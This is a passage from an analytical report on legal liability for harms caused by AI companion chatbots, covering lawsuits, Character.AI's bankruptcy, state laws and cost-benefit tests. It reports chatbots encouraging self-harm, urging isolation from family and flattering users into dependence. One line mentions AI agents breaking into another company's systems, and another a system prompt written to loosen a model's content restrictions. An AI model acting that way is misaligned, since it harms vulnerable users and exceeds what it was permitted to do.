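Garcia alleged that even the characters users write on Character.AI depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

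The student who wrote Bram would be a poor target for a lawsuit. Someone who invents a gloomy lighthouse keeper for a story can hardly foresee that a stranger will confide in him every night, and the student can't read her messages or block Bram's replies. The case would be much stronger against a creator who wrote a character to push vulnerable people towards self-harm.

The operator's terms of service may require the student to reimburse it, though a student is unlikely to have the money. Those terms don't take away the injured woman's right to sue the operator for its own conduct. The student's role could still reduce what the operator pays, because in many states a jury can assign part of the fault to someone who isn't a defendant. Once users have reported Bram as dangerous, an operator that leaves him online has a much weaker excuse.

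A user's own conduct can also reduce the damages, as OpenAI hopes to show in the Raine case. A company may find it harder to shift the blame when a user deliberately attacks someone else. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which arose from a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court didn't let the businesses accused of poor security reduce their share of the damages by blaming the gunman. That decision could help the widow with her claim over the Florida State University shooting, if Florida law governs it.

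### When anyone can run the model

Character.AI eventually stopped relying on its own models. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, as saying the company cut costs by adapting freely downloadable open-weight models.

A supplier that rents out a model can correct it, refuse a customer or shut it down, but it can do none of this to other people's copies once it has published the weights. It also can't see conversations on those copies, so a plaintiff couldn't plausibly accuse it of ignoring a particular user in danger. She would have to challenge the decision to release the model, perhaps by showing that earlier tests had found that it encouraged users' suicidal thoughts. Testing before release is more important for an open-weight model because the supplier can't fix those copies later.

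An operator with its own copy of the model has more control over it and could apply activation capping, the internal correction that Lu and her colleagues tested. It also couldn't blame the supplier for a sudden change in Bram's behaviour, since the copy changes only when the operator changes it.

If Bram's user runs the model on her own computer, there is no operator. She wouldn't have to worry about a company taking Bram away, but none would notice if she were in crisis, and the model's supplier might be the only one she could sue. In Europe even that suit could fail, because the new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial companion is still liable for its defects.

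### Why the character can't be the defendant

Nobody can sue Bram, because a defendant must be a human being or an organisation that the law treats as a person. He also owns nothing, so a judgment against him would be worthless.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when the chatbot told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called the airline's argument a "remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

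The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it fits a customer-service assistant better than a companion. Moffatt reasonably took the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's, but Bram's user doesn't take what Bram says about her sister as the operator's opinion, so she would need another legal ground, such as negligence or a defective design.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers suppliers and operators, and might cover some character creators. It doesn't make any of them automatically liable. They can still argue that the reply didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that Adam Raine would have died even without ChatGPT.

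### Prison for the developers of Alien Chat

Developers can also face criminal charges. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced the main developer to four years in prison and his colleague to 18 months. The court found that 3,618 of 12,495 sampled chat passages were obscene.

The developers hadn't written those passages or trained the language model the app used. But the court held that the system prompt they wrote had loosened the model's restrictions on sexual content, and it therefore treated them as producers of the output. The defence argued that they had wanted livelier characters, not obscenity. Both men appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 but adjourned without a ruling.

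The conviction is of little help in deciding who is responsible for a suicide, because the offence concerns a forbidden kind of content and requires no injured victim. An American court would also have to consider free speech. The treatment of the system prompt is more widely relevant, because a prompt records in writing what a developer instructed the model to do, and prosecutors or plaintiffs elsewhere could use it as evidence of intent.

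### Dividing the damages

When several parties share the blame, how much each pays depends partly on whether the others have any money. Suppose a court values the injury to Bram's user at $5 million, made up of $1 million for medical costs and lost income and $4 million for suffering. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the operator, 25% to the supplier and 15% to the student. The operator is bankrupt and the student has no money, so only the supplier can pay.

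| Rule | What the supplier pays |
|---|---|
| Florida: each party pays only its own share | 25% of $5 million = $1.25 million |
| California, negligence: full liability for financial losses, own share of the suffering | $1 million + 25% of $4 million = $2 million |
| California, strict product liability: supplier also covers the operator's share of the suffering | $1 million + 85% of $4 million = $4.4 million |

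The last rule comes from *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), in which a California appeals court considered companies that had supplied the same defective product. It would apply here only if a court treated the model and the app as one product. Strict liability could then more than double what the user recovers, even if she had to prove much the same facts as in a negligence case.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

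On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared.

Running costs seem to have been the biggest problem. Bot Mutiny summarises figures that 404 Media reported from Adams's court declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, nearly twice the $5.3 million in total revenue it made in its best month, so it would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026. The company said that legal costs had contributed. The lawsuits may also have discouraged investors, and the ban on open-ended chat for minors may have driven away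 users.

CNN reported five family settlements, but it isn't known how much of the money was to come from Google. Any family that Character Technologies still owed in October would become one of its creditors. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before filing.

The states also had claims. Filing for bankruptcy automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company, but states can generally continue to enforce consumer-protection laws, as Kentucky is trying to do in its suit, though they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that on 14 October a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. The attorneys general later objected to the auction rules. Rijo (2026) reports in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's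 Disney sale rules* that the judge indicated he would overrule their objections, and the court approved the rules on 4 November.

The states' larger objection was to the sale of users' conversations. The company planned to transfer data from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia argued that state law forbade selling children's chats and that the platform couldn't change owners without the safeguards state law requires.

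Character.ai announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would buy the platform for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. Character.ai also said that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18. The court still had to approve both deals at a hearing planned for 7 and 8 December.

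The cash part of the winning bid for the platform was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's payment brings the total to $44.7 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid before ordinary creditors, so injured users with no special priority will probably not recover everything they are owed unless insurance makes up the difference.

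### What bankruptcy does to future claimants

Character Technologies asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer gets the app without the old lawsuits, and people with claims have to seek payment from the sale money. These terms help existing creditors because buyers will pay more, but they are hard on people who don't yet know they have a claim.

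Suppose a boy became dependent on a character in 2025 and attempts suicide in 2028. In *In re Grossman's* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a claim can arise when a product exposes someone to harm, even if the injury appears years later. The boy's claim might therefore date from 2025, against a company that no longer has any money. His best argument would be that nobody properly notified him of the bankruptcy. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York used that reasoning to let drivers pursue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a "free and clear" sale. Character.AI posted its court notice on its blog, where a child who had stopped using the app would be unlikely to see it. Rijo reports that the final auction rules dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

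The sale wouldn't protect the new owner from claims over what characters write afterward. Adult users will keep their chat histories, so a harmful conversation could begin under one owner and continue under the other, and each could blame the other's part of it. Excluding minors' chats from the sale protects the children's privacy, but those chats may be the best evidence in a child's lawsuit, so someone has to preserve them if the old company closes.

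A plaintiff would also need to find out whether the new owner has any money of its own. Hong reports that Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential.

Bankruptcy usually protects only the company that files. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan can't release other parties from claims unless the claimants consent. Families who haven't settled could still sue Google or the founders, but they would have to rely on the harder theories that *Garcia* left untested.

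### What insurance covers

A general liability policy pays for accidental bodily injury and usually for the lawyers who defend the claim. If a user of Bram died, the operator would probably turn to such a policy first. The insurer might argue that the death was no accident because the operator had deliberately designed Bram to prolong conversations. If the user had instead suffered depression but no physical harm, the insurer might also deny that there was any bodily injury. Professional policies for technology companies mainly cover customers' financial losses and often exclude bodily injury. Many policies that protect directors and officers also exclude it, so a founder could have to pay personally.

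Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so two companies that offer AI companions may have very different protection under otherwise similar policies. A few insurers sell policies for AI failures. One policy, which Armilla launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025, can pay when a system performs worse than it did in testing. That suits a chatbot whose error rate suddenly rises, but the policy may not pay if a companion works as designed and still hurts someone.

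Insurers are cautious partly because many companies rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the risks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and 25 would be extremely unlikely. Now suppose all the operators use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update harms a user at every operator. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in a year with a faulty update the insurer would owe $1 billion.

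A company's bankruptcy doesn't cancel its insurance. California requires liability policies to state that the insurer must still pay if the insured company becomes insolvent, and it lets an injured person who has won a judgment sue the insurer directly. A future claimant against a failed AI companion company could therefore recover more from its insurer than from the sale of its app, if the policy covers the injury and earlier claims haven't used up the policy's limit.

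## Consumer-protection suits and laws on companion chatbots

Insurance and bankruptcy rules help only people who can prove that a conversation injured them, and causation is often the hardest part of a private suit. A state attorney general can avoid much of that dispute because state consumer-protection laws forbid companies to mislead the public. The state can sue over what a company promised about its chatbot and seek penalties without linking any particular conversation to a death.

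### How a safety promise becomes a case

Under Florida's law, a deceptive act is a statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The state has to show that what the company told the public or left out was false or misleading, and that it could affect a reasonable consumer's decision, such as whether a parent lets a child use the app. The details vary, but a state seeking penalties usually doesn't have to find a consumer who read the company's statement, relied on it and was harmed.

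Suppose the operator's website promises that Bram will always point users to help in a crisis. Investigators run 200 test conversations with simulated users in crisis, and Bram gives a hotline number in 11 of them, about the rate the Singapore study found for companion apps. The state then has good evidence that the website's promise is false, regardless of what happened to the woman who talks to Bram every night. The company's usual defences are also weaker, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising and Section 230 doesn't cover a promise the company wrote itself.

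A company's public announcement of a guardrail can become evidence against it. The announcement records what the public was told and suggests that the company knew about the danger the guardrail was meant to prevent. Courts usually disregard vague boasts, known as puffery, because reasonable people don't take them as fact. "We care about your wellbeing" is probably puffery, but "we block all self-harm content" is a factual claim that one bad reply can disprove. A company would be safer publishing a measured error rate than promising that its chatbot will never produce such content.

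This could also encourage companies to publish less about their safeguards. Leaving out an important danger can still be deceptive, but a company that publishes less gives a state fewer statements to quote in a suit.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had urged technology companies to improve their safeguards against flattery and delusional output.

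The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes safety statements going back to January 2023, when the founder Noam Shazeer said the app would be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. A year later, the company's website said the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users" and listed forbidden content, including anything that glorified self-harm. In October 2025 the chief executive spoke of the need to "keep building the safest AI platform on the planet" for entertainment.

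"Safest on the planet" sounds like puffery, and "should never" could be a goal instead of a description. The list of forbidden content helps Kentucky's case more, because a parent could reasonably read it as an account of what a child would not see. The state also relies on omissions, alleging that the company never told consumers that characters would insist they were real, encourage isolation or engage in sexual conversations, or that the app had no effective age check.

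Kentucky's suit also covers the company's later guardrails. In October 2024 the company announced a crisis pop-up, better detection of harmful messages and a notice after an hour of use. In December it said that minors would see only characters its safety team had reviewed. Kentucky cites complaints from 2025 and argues that users could not have had the experiences they describe if the new controls had worked. Parental Insights, a tool introduced in March 2025, showed parents how long a child spent with each character but not what they discussed.

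The first public version of the complaint hid the details of those incidents because the company had marked its documents confidential. Kentucky released some of those details in October 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes allegations that one character insulted a user worried about their weight and gave them dangerous advice about eating, and that another encouraged a user's thoughts of self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the help centre about hostile replies, one of which urged suicide. According to the complaint, the help centre sent an automated message promising to look into it.

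The email is valuable evidence because it suggests the company received a warning after announcing its improvements. The examples don't show how common such replies were on a service with 20 million monthly users, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. A few incidents would be enough to disprove a promise that such replies would never occur, but Kentucky would need much more evidence if the company promised only reasonable effort.

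After Character.AI restricted chats for minors, Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. Kentucky responds that the restriction mainly stops children who give their real age, and that the company could reverse its voluntary measures at any time.

The state wants a court order against further deception, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,000 for each wilful violation. It makes separate claims about the use of children's chats to train the model. The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If, hypothetically, 50,000 Kentuckians saw one misleading safety page, the court might impose $2,000 for one violation or $100 million for 50,000. The company is bankrupt, so the state is unlikely to collect the larger amount. No ruling on whether the company deceived anyone had emerged by 5 December 2026.

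Other states could copy the approach. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) said in May that more suits might follow and that some companies had already begun changing their policies.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with OpenAI's web page on parental controls and the reply "Not so." The statements it challenges include a social media post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The post is a much better target than Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket, because it makes a specific claim to parents about the product's normal settings.

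OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens after Florida had sued. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of that version might help Florida, but they can't establish that the earlier post was false when OpenAI published it.

Four of Florida's ten claims rest on its consumer-protection law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Wilful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The other six claims are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, assisted mass shooters, weakened users' thinking and addicted teenagers. To recover damages for those injuries, the state would have to overcome the same causation problems as a bereaved family, but across a whole state.

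Even some of the consumer-protection claims raise those problems again. To prove that a practice was unfair, even if it wasn't deceptive, Florida has to show that it caused substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. OpenAI can point to many benefits of a chatbot that millions of Floridians use. The claim that OpenAI made false statements about safety is narrower and easier to prove.

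Florida seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features to release and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. If Florida can prove that, it won't have to treat the company and its chief executive as one, which is what Garcia tried to do with Character.AI and its founders.

So far the courts have ruled only on where to hear the case. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Cannon. The company argued that the suit raised questions of federal law. One of Florida's claims relies on alleged breaches of COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, which requires parental consent before a service knowingly collects data from children under 13. But the state brought that claim under its own consumer law, and in September the federal court returned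 the case to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

On 28 September Florida asked for an order that, before any trial, would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) also reports the request. If the wrong is a false statement about teenagers' safety, the request goes far beyond the natural remedy, which is to make OpenAI withdraw the statement or make it true. A limit on developing new models depends much more on Florida's broader claims about danger. No decision had emerged by 5 December.

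### The eight suits of October

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents.

The states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety partly through things other than advertisements, including its origins as a nonprofit, an unkept pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The age ratings may be the best evidence of the three, since parents use them to decide what a child can install. Few parents are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because of the computing pledge.

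The suits also cover bad medical and tax advice, the collection of children's data, and flattery that allegedly keeps users dependent. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of such agents. These issues have little to do with companions, but they show that when a company calls its whole operation safe, a state may use any failure as evidence against it.

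Counting Florida, courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims, and they could reach different conclusions about the same web page. OpenAI received a subpoena from several states in June, four months before the October suits. It told Fortune (2026) at the time that it would respond "constructively", took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and already had measures in place to protect users. No court had ruled on the states' allegations by 5 December.

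### California's SB 243, clause by clause

A deception case depends on what the company chose to say, whereas California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes duties on companies.

**Who is covered.** The law applies to an "operator", anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The student who wrote Bram isn't an operator, and neither is a supplier that only rents out the model. Coverage depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company advertises it, so a general assistant that remembers its users may be covered. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or certain business tasks, video game characters that can talk only about the game and not about subjects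 such as mental health, and simple voice assistants.

If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must give clear notice that it isn't. The operator of Bram, a lighthouse keeper from the 1890s, might argue that nobody would mistake him for a living person. That argument would be harder to make about a modern character who claims to be a nurse typing on her break.

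A companion chatbot may talk to users only if its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online. A company therefore can't avoid deception claims by staying silent about its crisis guardrail. If the app doesn't follow the published protocol, the state can sue the company over a false statement.

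The clause doesn't make clear whether an operator breaks the law every time its classifier misses a crisis, or only if it has no proper protocol. The wording mostly supports the second reading, since the duty is to maintain a protocol. But a plaintiff could argue that a protocol that didn't produce the required referral was not really in place. Under the first reading, the operator of the hypothetical service that misses 5,000 crises a week could owe $5 million a week at the law's minimum damages, if every user could show an injury.

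**Minors.** When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, it must also remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A child who talks to Bram for an hour every night might never see this reminder. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, it has a reason not to find out how old its users are. Separately, every operator must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

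From 1 July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. They must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, and the reports may not include personal information. An operator that reports 10,000 referrals may have caught nearly every crisis or only one in ten, and the law doesn't require an estimate of those it missed.

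Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The minimum helps users whose harm is hard to value in money, such as months of isolation. Users must still show that the violation caused their injury. It would be easy to prove that a chatbot missed a three-hour reminder, for example, but very hard to show that this caused a suicide attempt. The law adds to a company's other duties, so a company that complies with it can still be sued for negligence.

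### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and must refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user, adult or child, that the companion isn't human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a New Yorker who never got a crisis message would have to bring an ordinary injury suit.

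Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and effective from January 2027, goes furthest in regulating what a character may say to a minor. Operators must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. Examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, simulated loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave, and encouragement to withdraw from family and friends. The law would cover Bram's advice about the sister almost exactly if the user were a child. It also gives operators a legal duty to guard against several of the harmful traits that Knox and colleagues listed as hypotheses. Because the law directly regulates the content of conversations, it is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than a law that requires a notice.

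In 2026, Tennessee adopted a narrower rule that forbids companies to present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Compliance is much easier to test, because an investigator can search for characters called "Therapist" and ask them whether they hold a licence. But the rule wouldn't cover a character that acts as a counsellor without using the title.

### Rules in China and a fine in Italy

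China regulates the relationship between users and chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave a conversation.

The draft's crisis rules went well beyond the American laws. They required a human to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. A trained person might understand Bram's user better than a classifier does. But the company would need enough staff at all hours, and it would have to identify a relative whom the user might not want involved. Limiting the requirement to explicit statements would reduce the number of takeovers,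 but it would miss people who only hint.

Italy has applied general privacy law to companion chatbots. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately explained that use, and had no effective age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. The regulator didn't have to prove that Replika had injured anyone. But privacy law mainly governs how a company handles users' data, so a company could comply with it while its chatbot told a user to avoid her family.

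### What Congress has proposed

Two federal bills would go further than the state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original version would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot companies verify every user's age, and require a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human. It would also impose criminal fines of up to $100,000 for offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

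The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let individuals and governments sue in federal court over defective ones. That definition would settle by statute the question that divided the judges in the Character.AI and social media cases, though plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. Neither bill had become law by 30 November 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging Congress to create a duty of care for chatbot companies.

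Other federal proposals would limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also asked for a proposal under which Congress would override many of them. The order can't repeal state laws itself, and it excluded child-safety laws from the proposed override.

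The White House's recommendations of March 2026 would also leave states free to enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, so suits like Kentucky's would probably survive. A detailed law on adult companions would be at greater risk. The recommendations would also bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. OpenAI could try to use that provision against claims that ChatGPT assisted mass shooters. As of 5 December, no federal law overrode the states' companion laws.

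### Which duties require a result

Some of these duties require a particular outcome, while others require only a reasonable attempt.

| Duty | Where | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the companion is AI | New York; California for known minors | Result: the notice must appear |
| Avoid misleading safety claims | State consumer-protection laws | Result: the claim must be accurate |
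| Offer no virtual partners to minors | China | Result: the service must not be offered |
| Respond to suicidal users | California, New York | Mostly procedure: maintain a protocol or make reasonable efforts |
| Prevent sexual content or manipulation aimed at minors | California, Washington | Procedure: take reasonable measures |
| Report crisis referrals | California | Result for the report, none for the number of crises caught |

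Legislators have mostly demanded results where ordinary software can deliver them. A timer is enough to remind users every three hours that a chatbot is software, but recognising a remark as a possible sign of suicide takes judgment. The duties that are easiest to enforce may therefore prevent the least harm, since a user who knows that a character is software can still follow its advice.

### The argument over a duty of care

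A statutory duty of care is meant to close that gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate safety, and publish the results. The group cites figures showing that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 use AI, 24% of them daily, and argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards. It thinks OpenAI would probably have caught the weaknesses of ChatGPT for Teens before releasing it if such a duty had been in place.

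OpenAI already tested its models extensively and still missed problems, so that example is less convincing than it looks. A duty to test would help most if it changed what companies test, for instance by requiring long conversations with simulated teenagers instead of single replies. Publishing the results would also let outsiders compare products, which California's count of referrals won't let them do.

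Critics object that "reasonable care" is too vague. Bram's operator couldn't know in advance whether a gloomy character breaks the law, so it might make every character cheerful to be safe. Negligence law is just as vague, and companies in other industries operate under it. The objection is stronger when a regulator can impose penalties before anyone is hurt, and when the product consists of words. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California law that required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. A law that specifies which tests a company must run, or names particular techniques as Washington's does, would at least tell the operator what to change.

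A company can't give children extra protection without some idea of which users are children, and checking everyone's age affects adults too. If an age estimator wrongly flags 5% of 50 million adult users, 2.5 million adults must show an identity document or accept a children's version. Those documents can leak. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had reached a contractor's systems and might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos. People who tell a companion about their health or sexuality have particular reason to worry about attaching their names to the account. The best compromise may be to apply basic crisis protections to everyone, so that age matters only for things like sexual roleplay.

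A strict duty could also leave lonely users with less help, because the easiest way for an operator to avoid blame is to end the conversation whenever someone mentions despair, or to ban the users most likely to mention it. A well-drafted law could treat abandoning a user as a failure of care, and judge the operator on whether it kept the conversation open while offering better help. Even then, Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, so enforcing the duty only against the largest companies could send some of them to worse products.

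## How to weigh safety measures against the value of the product

A duty of reasonable care doesn't tell Bram's operator how much care is enough. The best-known answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, and Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution ($B$) with the probability of an accident without it ($P$) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause ($L$). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

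$$B<P\times L.$$

Most guardrails lower a risk without removing it, so for them the right-hand side is the expected loss that the guardrail would prevent.

### A worked example

Suppose conversations on the operator's app cause ten serious injuries a year, each valued by a court at $10 million. A crisis detector would cost $20 million a year and cut the injuries from ten to four. The operator could then pay reviewers another $40 million a year to read every flagged chat, day and night, which would cut the injuries from four to three. These figures are invented.

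| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Injuries left | Value of those injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Detector | $20 million | 4 | $40 million | $60 million |
| Detector and reviewers | $60 million | 3 | $30 million | $90 million |

The formula requires the detector, which costs $20 million and prevents $60 million of harm, but not the reviewers, who cost $40 million and prevent only $10 million. A court has to judge each safeguard separately to see this. Together they cost $60 million and prevent $70 million of harm, so a plaintiff's lawyer who presented them as one package could make the reviewers look worthwhile. A company could also bundle the detector with an extravagant safeguard and reject both.

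Once the operator has installed the detector, it is not liable in negligence for the four remaining injuries, so the victims bear the $40 million loss. No guardrail is perfect, so some injured users will always go uncompensated under negligence. Under strict liability, the operator would pay for any of the four injuries that a plaintiff could trace to a defect. It still wouldn't hire the reviewers, because they would save it at most $10 million in damages.

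How much the operator pays under strict liability depends on the test for a defect. A court that weighs risks against benefits would probably find that the app isn't defective even without the reviewers. A jury that asks what consumers expect could find a defect in all four cases.

The example also assumes that injured users can prove their cases. An operator without the detector should owe $60 million for the six injuries the detector would have prevented. But if only one in four of those victims can prove that the detector would have helped, the operator expects to pay $15 million, which is less than the detector costs. The difficulty of proving causation can therefore make carelessness profitable. Punitive damages, which a court can add to punish especially bad conduct, may restore some incentive to take care, but a victim who can't prove causation doesn't get those either.

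### What the formula leaves out

The company can't know in advance that the detector will prevent exactly six injuries, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide. At $10 million an injury, the detector is worth its cost if it prevents more than two injuries. The reviewers are worth theirs only if they prevent more than four, which is more than remain to be prevented. The decision is harder when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, and company tests don't help much if they use conversations chosen to be difficult. Jurors judge the decision afterward, knowing that somebody died, and may think the death was easier to foresee than it was.

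The burden also includes what users lose. If the detector wrongly interrupts ten million harmless chats a year and each interruption costs the user the equivalent of 50 cents, users lose $25 million a year. The operator's lost revenue is a poor measure of that loss. Bram's user may pay for a subscription because she can't stop talking to him at three in the morning, and a safeguard that ends this costs the operator money without making her worse off.

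Hand's formula compares the total cost of a precaution with the total expected loss, regardless of who bears them. In the example, four families bear $40 million between them. If the app had 20 million users, charging each of them $2 a year would cover the loss. A company's ability to spread a loss over its customers, which a bereaved family lacks, is one of the main arguments for strict liability.

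American regulators put a dollar value on preventing a death. The Department of Transportation uses about $13 million, based on what people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk. That is a sensible way to choose a guardrail before anyone knows whom it will save, but it doesn't measure what a particular child meant to her parents. No comparable figure exists for a year of isolation or a lost friendship, and an analyst who leaves such harms out in effect values them at zero.

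Companies may also be reluctant to write these calculations down. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against lives. A careful analysis did little to protect a company and could lead to higher punitive damages. Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done, without giving them Hand's formula. A memo that values four deaths at $40 million may look callous to them even if the arithmetic is right.

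### Two courts that accepted imperfect safeguards

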